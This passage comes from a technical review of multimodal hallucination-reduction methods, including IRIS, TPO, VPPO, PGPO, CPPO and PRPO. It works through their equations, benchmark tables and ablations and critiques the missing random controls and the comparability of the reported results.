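$$m' \approx m + \eta\, w\, \lVert \nabla m \rVert^2$$

The added term is never negative, whichever answer is more accurate, so the proof shows only that the model learns the order it receives. Whether that order is correct depends on the assumption, which Li and colleagues do not prove or measure against human judgments.

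They also state the condition in two ways that are not equivalent. The main text requires the order to be correct more often than not, while the appendix requires the average difference in accuracy to be positive. If nine pairs are ordered correctly with a difference of 0.1 each and a tenth is ordered incorrectly with a difference of 2, the order is correct 90% of the time, but the average difference is −0.11.

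Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers can strengthen a weak signal. If accuracy follows a normal distribution and the score ranks it perfectly, the average accuracy gap between the two is 2.33 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 when only two answers are sampled. If the correlation between score and accuracy is 0.2, the gap with five answers would be about 0.47 standard deviations, and the preferred answer would be more accurate in about 63% of pairs. But if the correlation is negative for some kind of image, sampling more answers makes the pairs worse.

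Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the score favors captions that mention a microwave whenever the picture shows a kitchen. Correctly ordered pairs from other scenes could keep the overall average positive while the model learns to invent microwaves in kitchens. DPO's weighting can make this worse, because it gives a wrongly ordered pair more weight when the policy correctly ranks the two captions the other way.

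A drop in hallucination after training doesn't confirm the assumption either. Li, Fan and colleagues ran one round of DPO on pairs of a model's own answers and varied how they chose the winner. The share of COCO captions with a hallucinated object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a trained reward model chose, 41.4% when an automatic check against reference answers did, and 41.2% when the choice was random. With random choice, the winners are on average no more accurate than the losers, and the first update averages out to zero. They do not explain why hallucination still fell in that case, and they conclude that the benefit of choosing pairs carefully is still unproven.

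Another reason IRIS needs a random control is that its visual and anchor losses use only the preferred answer, so they could reduce hallucination even if that answer were chosen at random. Li and colleagues compare their combined score with $r_{\text{image}}$ and $r_{\text{text}}$ alone, but not with a random choice under the same three losses.

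## What the IRIS experiments show

Two rounds of IRIS cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions that contain a hallucination from 40.4% to 11.3% on the AMBER benchmark. About half of that drop comes from fine-tuning on human-corrected answers, before the model has ranked anything. Most of the rest depends on the visual loss, which compares a clear image with a noisy one. The reward IRIS is named after probably helps in the second round, but the experiments do not show how much.

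### Results after two rounds

The table gives the scores Li and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.5-7B before training, after each round of IRIS, and after training with RLAIF-V or OPA-DPO, the two strongest methods in their comparison that use external feedback. All columns are percentages except the MMHal-Bench score, where higher is better.

| Model | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage | AMBER hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
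|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.8 | 50.1 | 40.4 | 54.7 | 26.5 | 2.18 | 59 |
| IRIS, round 1 | 3.8 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 8.45 | 2.34 | 50 |
| IRIS, round 2 | 2.4 | 51.1 | 11.3 | 8.66 | 4.56 | 2.42 | 50 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.0 | 50.4 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 3.70 | 3.00 | 38 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.2 | 47.9 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 4.25 | 2.83 | 45 |

Coverage rose by one point, so the model did not get these scores by describing less. Other rewards have lowered coverage. When Zhang and colleagues used raw CLIP similarity, a standard measure of how well a text matches an image, as the reward, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 24.4%, but its coverage fell from 51.0% to 41.7% and its CHAIR score got worse.

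The 13-billion-parameter model improved less on AMBER than the smaller model. Its hallucination rate fell from 37.2% to 18.0% and its CHAIR from 8.8% to 3.5%, while coverage rose from 50.3% to 52.2%. Its hallucination rate started lower than the smaller model's but finished higher. The second round lowered that rate by only 2.2 points, compared with 6.2 for the smaller model. On Object HalBench, the larger model's CHAIRs fell from 49.3% to 10.0%.

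### Comparison with external feedback

On AMBER, IRIS and OPA-DPO have nearly the same hallucination rate. The gap of 0.3 percentage points amounts to three descriptions out of 1,004, and IRIS's descriptions mention 3.2 percentage points more of the annotated objects. RLAIF-V has a higher hallucination rate than either.

The ranking is different on MMHal-Bench, where both external methods clearly beat IRIS and the second round of IRIS did not lower the hallucination rate. Li and colleagues suggest that the benchmark emphasises counting and relations, while their method mainly reduces invented objects and attributes. That may be right, although the warm-up data included counting and relation errors, since the human corrections in RLHF-V fix many wrong positions and numbers. The 13-billion-parameter model did better, with its score rising from 2.31 to 2.86.

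The Object HalBench columns are harder to compare. IRIS has the lowest CHAIRs of the three trained models but the highest CHAIRi. CHAIRi is about half of CHAIRs for the untrained model and IRIS, but about a quarter for RLAIF-V and a third for OPA-DPO. *RLAIF-V* reports a CHAIRs of 10.5% and a CHAIRi of 5.2% for its trained model, a ratio that is also about half. The ratios most likely differ because the IRIS table combines figures from different test setups. With the original RLAIF-V figure, IRIS's lead on CHAIRs shrinks from about seven points to about two.

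Comparing each method with the baseline that its own researchers ran avoids some of this. On AMBER, IRIS reduced the smaller model's hallucination rate by 72% and OPA-DPO reduced it by 67%. On Object HalBench, the reductions were 84% for IRIS and 81% for RLAIF-V. For the 13-billion-parameter model, OPA-DPO did better than IRIS on AMBER. Yang and colleagues used it to lower the hallucination rate from 31.8% to 12.8%, a 60% reduction, compared with 52% for IRIS. The IRIS comparison for that model size omits OPA-DPO.

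IRIS does about as well as the best external methods on object hallucination in descriptions for one small model, but it does worse than they do on MMHal-Bench.

### How much comes from human corrections

IRIS uses human corrections in its warm-up, although Li and colleagues list its feedback as "implicit reward" and write that the entire pipeline runs without external human or AI feedback.

Four runs on LLaVA-1.5-7B, two with the warm-up and two without, help to separate the human contribution. In each group, one run trains on fixed preference pairs from RLHF-V and the other trains on pairs that the model generates and ranks.

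| Warm-up | Preference pairs | AMBER hallucination rate: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Object HalBench CHAIRs: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Self-generated | 25.5 | 17.5 | 11.3 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| Yes | Fixed human | 25.5 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| No | Self-generated | 29.8 | 19.8 | 14.4 | 43.3 | 23.6 | 18.3 |
| No | Fixed human | 29.8 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 43.3 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

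The warm-up alone lowers the AMBER hallucination rate from the untrained model's 40.4% to 25.5%, about half of the total 29.1-point drop. On Object HalBench, it lowers CHAIRs from 54.7% to 24.0%, about two-thirds of the total drop. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers had a similar effect in OPA-DPO.

From the same starting point of 25.5%, self-generated pairs lower the rate by another 14.2 points and fixed human pairs by 6.5. This is good evidence for training on the model's own answers, and it agrees with an experiment in *RLAIF-V*. In that experiment, training on pairs of answers sampled from one model under identical conditions led to a CHAIRs of 10.1%, compared with 25.7% without that rule and 28.5% with the human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V. Two answers from the same model share a style, so training can focus on their content.

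The comparison is weaker evidence about the reward because the two kinds of pairs differ both in who wrote the answers and in how the winner was chosen. Either difference could explain the gap. The self-generated run also includes some human-corrected replacements.

### The run without a warm-up

The two runs without a warm-up should start from the untrained model, at 40.4% on AMBER and 54.7% on Object HalBench, but they start at 29.8% and 43.3%. Differences between laboratories cannot easily explain the gap, since other researchers report AMBER figures between 34.7% and 36.4% for the untrained model.

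The first round also has a logical problem. IRIS scores the first set of answers by how much the warm-up changed their probabilities. Without a warm-up, the two models compared are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and all five answers tie. Yet the self-generated run improved by ten points in that round. The discussion of the experiment does not explain how the scoring worked.

The starting model may have had some other training. The scores could then differ, but the run would not show what happens without fine-tuning. The researchers may instead have tested the model under different settings, such as a shorter limit on responses. If 29.8% is the untrained model's score under the settings they used for the final model, IRIS lowered the rate by 18.5 points in all, and the warm-up accounts for only 4.3 of them. A third possibility is that numerical noise broke the ties. The run would then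 amount to picking winners at random, and its ten-point improvement would be evidence that the ranking is not important.

The claim that the warm-up supplies half the gain therefore depends on the 40.4% baseline. That claim is the most natural reading of the main results, but this experiment leaves it uncertain.

### The loss that does most of the work

Li and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of the three IRIS losses: ordinary DPO, the visual loss and the anchor. Before this stage, the warmed-up model scored 25.5% on AMBER and 24.0% on Object HalBench.

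| Losses | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.8 | 30.7 | 18.0 |
| DPO and anchor | 4.9 | 25.4 | 19.3 |
| DPO and visual | 2.9 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| All three | 2.4 | 11.3 | 8.66 |

DPO is the only one of the three that uses the rejected answer, so only it learns directly which answer the reward ranked last. Training with DPO alone raised the AMBER hallucination rate about five points above its level after the warm-up, and adding the anchor brought it back to that level. But DPO alone also lowered CHAIRs from 24.0% to 18.0%, so the pairs carried some useful information, though part of that could come from the human-corrected replacements.

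Almost all the improvement on AMBER after the warm-up appears only when the visual loss is used. In a separate experiment that varied the weight $\lambda$ of this loss, the hallucination rate fell from 25.4% at a weight of 0 to 19.7% at 0.3, 15.8% at 0.5, 14.4% at 0.7 and 11.3% at 1.0, then rose slightly to 12.9% at 1.2. Random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce such a regular decline.

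The hallucination rate also depends heavily on how the image is damaged. After two rounds, it was 11.3% with noise, 15.7% with a random crop, 19.3% with a black image and 21.6% with another image from the training set. One possible reason is that a black or unrelated image is too easy to tell apart from the original, so the model can lower the loss without attending to detail. A noisy copy keeps the scene's coarse layout, so the model has to use finer evidence to distinguish it from the original.

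The visual loss, like the reward, is an internal signal, but it does not rank answers. Much of OPA-DPO's success also depends on a similar loss. The experiments therefore support training for visual dependence more strongly than they support ranking answers by implicit reward.

### How much the ranking adds

To test the reward, Li and colleagues changed only the score that selects the best and worst answers. The image-only score is $r_{\text{image}}$ and the text-only score is $r_{\text{text}}$, both without the penalty.

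| Score | AMBER hallucination rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Object HalBench CHAIRs, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 17.9 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 15.2 |
| Image-only | 17.8 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 14.1 |
| Combined | 17.5 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |

In round one, the choice makes almost no difference, with AMBER rates spanning 0.4 points, or four descriptions. The text-only score never uses the image, so it should have done clearly worse if the first round worked by finding answers that the image supports. Perhaps both scores mainly favour answers that resemble the human corrections, which people had already checked against the image. It is also possible that the first round works about equally well with any reasonable choice of winner.

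The best evidence for the combined score comes from round two, where it outperforms the image-only score by 3.2 points on AMBER and 5.5 on Object HalBench, and does better on every other measure in the experiment.

A second experiment, which varied the penalty strength $\gamma$, makes the AMBER lead look less certain. At $\gamma = 0$ the combined score becomes the image-only score, so the two experiments should agree. They do in round one, at 17.8%, but in round two the image-only rate is 14.5% in one table and 12.8% in the other. If these are two runs of the same configuration, chance alone can move the result by 1.7 points, and the penalty lowers the rate by either 3.2 points or 1.5.

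The AMBER hallucination rates for other values of $\gamma$ do not settle the matter:

| $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 19.1 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 21.8 |
| Round 2 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 16.8 |

IRIS uses 0.7, the best of the nine values in both rounds, but the rates do not change smoothly around it. In round one, the rate is 20.9% at 0.5, 17.5% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1.0. Picking the best of nine noisy results makes the chosen setting look better than it is, especially when the same benchmark is used both to choose the setting and to report the final score.

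After round two, the results for all values of $\gamma$ and for the text-only score were between 11.3% and 16.8%. The warm-up's result was 25.5%, so the worst of these improved on it by 8.7 points and the best by 14.2. About 60% of the largest improvement therefore occurred regardless of which of these scores selected the pairs.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of answers per prompt. If the score tracks accuracy, more answers should give better pairs. With 3, 5 and 10 answers, the AMBER rate was 12.1%, 11.3% and 12.2%, and CHAIRs was 7.66%, 8.66% and 6.0%. They interpret these results as robustness. A score that carried little information would also give flat AMBER results, but the lower CHAIRs with ten answers is some evidence that the score is informative.

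None of these experiments includes repeat runs or error bars. With 1,004 images, a rate of 11.3% has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of images alone, and variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty.

Implicit rewards can usefully rank a model's answers in other conditions. In *RLAIF-V*, using the trained model's length-normalised implicit reward to choose among 32 answers lowered CHAIRs from 10.5% to 6.8%. However, that model was trained on pairs that a stronger model had checked claim by claim, so its reward was based on more accurate judgements.

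### The missing random control

A random control would keep the warm-up, the five sampled answers and all three losses, but pick the winning and losing answers at random. Comparing text-only, image-only and combined scores cannot replace this control, because all three scores come from the same pair of models and may work for the same reason.

Results with ordinary DPO do not predict how such a control would turn out. In the experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues, random pairs lowered caption hallucination by 3.4 points. In *RLAIF-V*, pairs whose order matched human judgement only 66.7% of the time left CHAIRs at 53.1%, barely below the untrained model's 54.5%. Pairs with 90.0% agreement brought it down to 33.0%, and pairs with 96.7% agreement to 20.6%. Accurate ranking therefore matters a great deal with DPO alone, but in IRIS the visual loss might make up for a poor ranking.

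The control would also require switching off the replacements in both runs. Random pairs would probably conflict with the human corrections more often, so IRIS would otherwise replace more of them, and the control could end up with more human text than the method it is meant to test.

The preprint reports no random-selection control, and the ICML abstract does not mention one. Li and colleagues have released their code, and the experiment would take little compute. By their timings, sampling and training take two hours per round on eight GPUs, and random selection needs no scoring. Asking people to judge a few hundred of the ranked pairs would be a more direct check, since it would show how often the preferred answer is the more accurate one.

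### General ability and the limit on rounds

A third round of training makes the model worse at general tasks. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers to varied questions about images, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.7 before training, 56.3 after round one, 56.4 after round two and 53.2 after round three. The larger model scored 64.9, 64.8, 65.9 and 61.8 at the same points.

The average score was stable over the first two rounds, but results diverged by question type. After round two, the smaller model had gained 10.3 points on conversation and lost 7.3 on complex reasoning, while the larger model had gained 9.6 and lost 5.9. Training against hallucination therefore lowered complex reasoning scores well before the overall score fell.

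The anchor limits the damage. Without it, the smaller model's overall score after two rounds was 52.3 and its complex reasoning score was 48.5, compared with 57.5 for the full method. IRIS therefore keeps the anchor, even though the AMBER hallucination rate is slightly lower without it.

### Data and computing cost

IRIS needs several thousand pairs to reduce hallucination substantially. With 1,000 pairs, two rounds lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 25.5% to 23.8%, while CHAIRs rose from 24.0% to 24.3%. With 3,000 pairs, the AMBER rate fell to 13.3% and CHAIRs to 11.0%, close to the results with all 5,700.

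Building the pairs takes little compute. Sampling answers to 5,700 prompts takes an hour on eight H20 GPUs and scoring them takes half an hour, for a total of 0.26 hours per 1,000 prompts. For RLAIF-V, Li and colleagues cite another team's figure of 66 hours for 22,000 examples on eight A100 GPUs, or 3.00 hours per 1,000. Most of that time is spent checking each claim separately with a large model.

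The ratio is about 11.5, but it is approximate because the hardware and software differed. In their main text, Li and colleagues claim a reduction of about 40 times. That is close to the ratio of the total hours, 66 to 1.5, which includes the saving from IRIS's smaller dataset. IRIS repeats the work in its second round, so a full run takes three hours of sampling and scoring plus two of preference training. These figures exclude the warm-up and the time annotators spent correcting the answers used in it.

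## Measuring how much each token depends on the image

IRIS compares the probability of a whole answer with and without the image, so one invented object in a long caption barely changes the average. Several other methods make the comparison at each token. TPO (2024) uses the result to reduce hallucination. VPPO (2025) and three methods from 2026, CPPO, PGPO and PRPO, use it to train models on visual reasoning problems, mostly mathematics with diagrams, where answers are rewarded for matching an answer key.

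### A score for each word

Suppose a model has written "A plate of broccoli and a" about a photograph that shows a spoon and no fork. To keep the arithmetic short, allow only two next words. With the image, "spoon" has a probability of 0.8 and "fork" 0.2. With the image blacked out and the text unchanged, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, because the language prior favours forks. The visual dependence at this position is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

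$$S_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p \,\|\, p'\big] = \sum_{w} p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the next-word probabilities with the true image and the damaged one. The sum is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.785 - 0.251$, or about 0.53 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A function word whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.94 scores about 0.001 nats, more than 500 times less.

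Because the preceding text is the same in both passes, $S_t$ measures how much the image helps predict a token beyond what that text already provides. Once a caption has mentioned a spoon, a second "spoon" is easy to predict without the image and scores low, although it is just as accurate. An object that nearly always appears in the kind of scene being described can also score low, even when it is in the image.

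*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured the score for each token in answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote to geometry problems. Most tokens scored close to zero, and a small minority scored high. The high-scoring tokens were mainly numbers and geometric terms but also included "since" and "therefore". These two words name nothing in the diagram, but their probabilities probably change because damaging the diagram changes which step of the argument comes next.

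### TPO and the hallucination benchmarks

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, add a token-level score to DPO. TPO does not use the KL divergence. It takes the raw score $z$ that the output layer gives to the written token, before the softmax, and subtracts the raw score for the same token when the image is noisy:

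$$s_t = z(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - z(y_t \mid \tilde{v}, x, y_{<t})$$

A logistic function turns $s_t$ into a reward between 0.5 and 1.5:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the preferred answer} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the rejected answer} \end{cases}$$

The loss compares this reward under the policy with the same reward under the reference model. If $R(y)$ is the usual log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two models, then

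$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[R(y_w) + C(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[R(y_l) + C(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad C(y) = \sum_t \log\frac{c_t^{\theta}}{c_t^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Suppose training raises $s_t$ for "spoon" in a preferred answer from 0 to 2. The word's reward rises from 1 to 1.38, which lowers the loss as much as making it 1.38 times as probable would.

TPO still relies on people to decide which answer is better. It trains on about 5,000 preference pairs from RLHF-V and ignores only the annotators' record of which segments they corrected. The table gives percentages for three benchmarks, all made up of questions about images. HallusionBench includes questions about manually edited images, where relying on prior knowledge gives the wrong answer.

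| Model | Training | AMBER yes/no accuracy | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 71.7 | 61.5 | 47.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 77.5 | 58.3 | 43.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TPO | 79.3 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 71.3 | 53.1 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO | 83.2 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | TPO | 83.9 | 45.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 86.5 | 29.0 | 64.0 |
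| Qwen2-VL-7B | DPO | 86.5 | 28.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | TPO | 86.4 | 18.8 | 65.2 |

TPO has a lower hallucination rate than DPO on MMHal-Bench for all three models, but the benchmark has 96 questions, so the differences are only seven, five and nine answers. On AMBER, most of the LLaVA models' improvement comes from DPO on the human preferences. For image descriptions, Gu and colleagues report CHAIR without coverage, so shorter captions could explain part of that result.

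The questions about edited images provide better evidence that TPO reduces reliance on the language prior. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.4% on these questions and fell from 42.6% to 41.8% on questions about the original images.

### What TPO's reward measures

TPO's loss favours a higher $s_t$ in both answers, including the rejected one. That seems wrong for a hallucinated word. If the rejected answer mentions a fork that isn't in the image, the image should make "fork" less likely than the language prior does, so $s_t$ should be negative, but TPO pushes it up. The damage may be small, because most of the words in RLHF-V's rejected answers are accurate. When Gu and colleagues applied the reward only to the rejected answers, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 53.1%, compared with 56.3% when they applied it only to the preferred ones. Reversing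 the reward in both answers raised the rate to 64.6%, which is worse than with no training.

The researchers also varied the noise. The rate was 51.0% with 500 of 1,000 noise steps and 55.2% with a white image in place of the noisy one. IRIS's visual loss also worked better with noise than with a blank image.

At zero steps, the second image differs from the original only by small losses from converting it to numbers and back. The MMHal-Bench rate was then 58.3%, the same as for DPO, as one would expect if the benefit comes from comparing a clear image with a damaged one. But HallusionBench accuracy was 49.4%, much closer to TPO's 50.2% than to DPO's 43.8%. Most of TPO's advantage over DPO on that benchmark therefore does not depend on removing visual information. Gu and colleagues attribute the result to the conversion losses.

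Using raw scores creates another problem. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 4 to every word's raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a model did this only when the image was clear, every $s_t$ would rise by 4, but the model would write the same text.

The measurements after training look somewhat like a uniform shift. On MMHal-Bench's reference answers, the average $s_t$ rose from 1.83 to 5.72 for nouns and adjectives and from 0.90 to 4.87 for all other words, almost the same increase. After the logistic function, the averages after training correspond to rewards of about 1.497 and 1.492, so the reward hardly distinguishes visual words from function words any more. TPO did change the model's answers, so a uniform shift cannot be its only effect. Repeating the measurement with log-probabilities would show how much of the increase reflects greater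 dependence on the image.

### Choosing which tokens learn from a correct answer

VPPO, the method that Huang and colleagues built on their measurements, checks answers against an answer key. The model generates eight answers to each problem, and each answer earns 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO spreads the credit evenly across tokens, but VPPO updates the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest visual dependence. It scores each token's dependence by comparing the true image with a copy in which about half of the small square patches are blackened.

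VPPO also multiplies each answer's advantage by a factor that rises with the answer's average dependence on the image, starting at 0.9 for the lowest answer in the batch. Neither step can turn a penalty into a reward, because the answer key determines whether a token becomes more or less likely and the internal signal only affects by how much. But if the model correctly reads an angle as 50° and then makes an arithmetic mistake, the penalty may fall on "50" instead of the faulty step.

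The IRIS experiments lack a random control, but Huang and colleagues ran one. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DAPO and changed only which tokens received the update. The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks.

| Tokens that receive the update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 55.0 |
| A random 40% | 54.8 |
| The 20% with the most uncertain prediction | 56.0 |
| The 40% with the highest visual dependence | 57.1 |

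Uncertainty here is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. A 20% share worked best of the four tested. Selection by visual dependence beat random selection on all eight benchmarks, and adding the answer-level factor raised the average to 57.5%. These results are good evidence that the signal itself helps, but each accuracy figure averages several sampled answers from one trained model, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

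The control also rules out lower variance alone as the explanation for the accuracy gain. Huang and colleagues show that updating on a fraction $k$ of the tokens cuts the variance of the update to about $k$ times its original value, before a small adjustment for the answer-level factor. Their derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the contributions of different tokens are uncorrelated and equal in size, so the reduction does not depend on which tokens are chosen. Updating on a random 40% of the tokens should therefore cut the variance to about 40%, just as updating on the selected 40% does, yet it did not improve accuracy.

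### Weights instead of a cutoff

PGPO, from Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, replaces VPPO's cutoff with continuous weights. It removes the image entirely for the comparison, takes $\log(1 + S_t)$ to limit the effect of extreme values, and rescales the results within each answer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For a rescaled score $I_t$, the weight before normalization is

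$$\omega(I_t) = \begin{cases} I_t/\tau & \text{if } I_t < \tau \\ 1 + b\,\dfrac{I_t - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } I_t \ge \tau \end{cases} \qquad \tau = 0.4,\; b = 2$$

PGPO then scales the weights so that their sum equals the number of tokens. For example, if a ten-token answer has eight tokens with a score of 0, one with 0.7 and one with 1, the formula gives weights of 0, 2 and 3, and scaling turns them into 0, 4 and 6. Two tokens receive all the credit, but the total weight is the same as under GRPO.

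This keeps the size of the updates stable, but it also hides how much an answer uses the image overall. Even in an answer that barely depends on the image, the most dependent token gets a score of 1. VPPO's answer-level factor keeps some of this information.

Ye and colleagues tested the parts of the formula on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, accuracy was 58.8% with DAPO and 62.1% with PGPO. Setting $\tau = 1$, which makes the weights proportional to the scores, gave 60.3%. Setting $\tau = 0$, which limits the weights before scaling to between 1 and 3, gave 59.0%. They conclude that reducing credit for irrelevant tokens matters more than increasing it for visual ones. But after scaling, both settings of $\tau$ do both, and they differ mainly in how steeply the weights rise with the scores.

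Accuracy depends heavily on the settings. At $\tau = 0.6$ with the same $b$, it was 56.1%, lower than DAPO's. Two of the six combinations that Ye and colleagues tried did worse than DAPO on MathVerse.

### Training the dependence itself

*CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) does more than redistribute credit, because it keeps GRPO's reward from the answer key and adds a loss that trains selected tokens to depend on the image.

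To select the tokens, CPPO measures how much the entropy of the next-token probabilities rises when it hides the relevant part of the image. In the spoon example, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.61. But entropy can miss a change that the KL divergence detects. For example, if the image shows a green banana, the model might give "green" a probability of 0.9 and "yellow" 0.1. Without the image, the language prior reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats, but the entropy stays the same because the two values have only swapped. CPPO can therefore overlook a word where the image overrides a strong language prior, the kind of modality conflict that training against hallucination most needs to address.

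For each selected token, CPPO also computes the probabilities under a harmless change, such as mild noise or a small shift in brightness. Let $D^+$ be the KL divergence from the original probabilities to those under the harmless change, and $D^-$ the divergence to those with the relevant content hidden. The added loss, a standard contrastive loss called InfoNCE, simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{D^- - D^+}{\tau}\right)$$

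where $\tau$ is now a temperature. The loss falls when hiding the content changes the prediction more and the harmless change affects it less. Its pull weakens as the gap grows. Rezaei and colleagues contrast it with PAPO, an earlier method that directly rewards a large divergence at every token. They argue that such a reward has no upper limit and can make training collapse.

The CPPO paper also argues that increasing the divergence on a misperceived word reinforces the mistake, so CPPO applies its loss only to answers that score above their group's average. With a right-or-wrong reward, these are the correct answers. The answer key verifies only the final result, though the paper describes the selected words in those answers as accurate and verified. A model can misread a length that the solution never needs, or misread the image and pick the right option by luck, and CPPO would then strengthen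 the link between the image and the wrong reading.

### A wrong word can depend on the image

$S_t$ does not measure whether a token correctly describes the image. If the handle of the spoon looks like a fork's, the model may give "fork" a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.3 without it. The score is then 0.53 nats, the same as for the correct word.

The KL divergence also describes a position in the text, not the word that the model chose there. In the original example, the score is 0.53 whether the model writes "spoon" or "fork", even though the image made "fork" less likely. Estimating the divergence from the chosen word can make this worse. VPPO uses a low-variance estimate to save memory, and the usual formula for one is

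$$\hat{S}_t = r - 1 - \ln r, \qquad r = \frac{p'(y_t)}{p(y_t)}$$

This gives 0.36 for "spoon" and 1.25 for "fork". The average over many samples is still 0.53, but if VPPO follows the usual formula, the hallucinated word counts as more than three times as visually dependent as the correct one.

A signed measure would separate these two cases, because removing the image lowers the log-probability of "spoon" by 0.98 and raises that of "fork" by 1.25. The sign would not help with the misleading handle, because there the image supports the wrong word.

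Dependence still carries some information about accuracy. Ye and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B caption images and found that correct object words had a higher average dependence than hallucinated ones. This fits Wang and Lai's results on image dependence in hidden states. But a difference between averages allows many individual exceptions. Gu and colleagues show one answer in which the model hallucinated "USB" even though its attention to the image was high.

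VPPO and PGPO limit the harm by checking the final answer against an answer key. When a misread number leads to a wrong result, the penalty is concentrated on that number because it depends heavily on the image. A method that rewarded dependence alone would reinforce the misreading. An ordinary image description has no single final answer to check, so these methods would need another source of judgement to be used for captioning.

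### PRPO and fragile dependence

A high score can also come from an unstable prediction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRPO* that some words change both when most of the image is hidden and when the image is altered too slightly for a person to see. They call these words brittle anchors. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to MathVerse problems, both the brittle and the stable words were mostly numbers, geometric terms and labels of points, so the type of word does not distinguish them.

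PRPO therefore computes two divergences. $S_t$ compares the true image with a heavily masked one, and $S'_t$ compares it with a copy that has tiny random changes. The corrected score is

$$\mathrm{RVD}_t = S_t \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{S'_t}{S_t + \eta}\right)$$

When the constant $\eta$ is small, the corrected score is close to $S_t - S'_t$, with negative values set to zero. If "spoon" scores 0.53 under masking and 0.03 under tiny changes, its corrected score is 0.50. If it instead scores 0.50 under tiny changes, its corrected score drops to 0.03. A brittle word can still score high after the correction. With $S_t = 3$ and $S'_t = 1.5$, it keeps a score of 1.5, three times that of "spoon" in the stable case.

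Stability does not guarantee accuracy either. A model that still misreads 50° as 60° when the pixels change slightly would get a high corrected score for "60".

PRPO passes the score through an S-shaped curve and multiplies the token's advantage by the result. Like VPPO and PGPO, it uses an answer key to judge which answers are right. The curve has a lower limit of 0.1 and an upper limit of 4, but the published settings do not seem to use the full range. Li and colleagues report that the vast majority of tokens have an $S_t$ below 0.1. If their threshold, set by a percentile of the scores, is also below 0.1, the formula gives a token with no visual dependence a weight of at least 1.86. The tokens that depend most on the image would then get only about twice the weight of those that depend least.

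Raising the threshold from the 25th to the 40th percentile lowered average accuracy from 61.9% to 47.2%, far more than such a small change in the weights should cause. The code may rescale the scores first, or that training run may have collapsed.

Removing the stability correction lowered average accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to more hallucination in long reasoning, but they measured only accuracy in this ablation.

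They also compared ways of measuring dependence for credit assignment, using six of the benchmarks. Accuracy was 60.2% with the corrected score, 58.8% with the KL divergence alone and 59.2% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL. It was only 52.8% with the drop in the chosen word's probability, even though that measure is signed and can separate "spoon" from "fork" in the earlier example.

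### Results on visual reasoning

VPPO, CPPO, PGPO and PRPO report accuracy on reasoning problems, not hallucination rates. The two are related, since an error analysis by Li and colleagues found that most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures on MathVerse came from misreading the diagram and relatively few from faulty reasoning alone. But a model can get better at reading angles and lengths without becoming less likely to describe nonexistent objects in a caption.

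The table gives average accuracy in percent for versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Each paper uses its own set of benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model size | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the token signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | 7B | 38.3 | 55.0 (DAPO) | 57.5 |
| VPPO | 32B | 57.0 | 63.5 (DAPO) | 64.6 |
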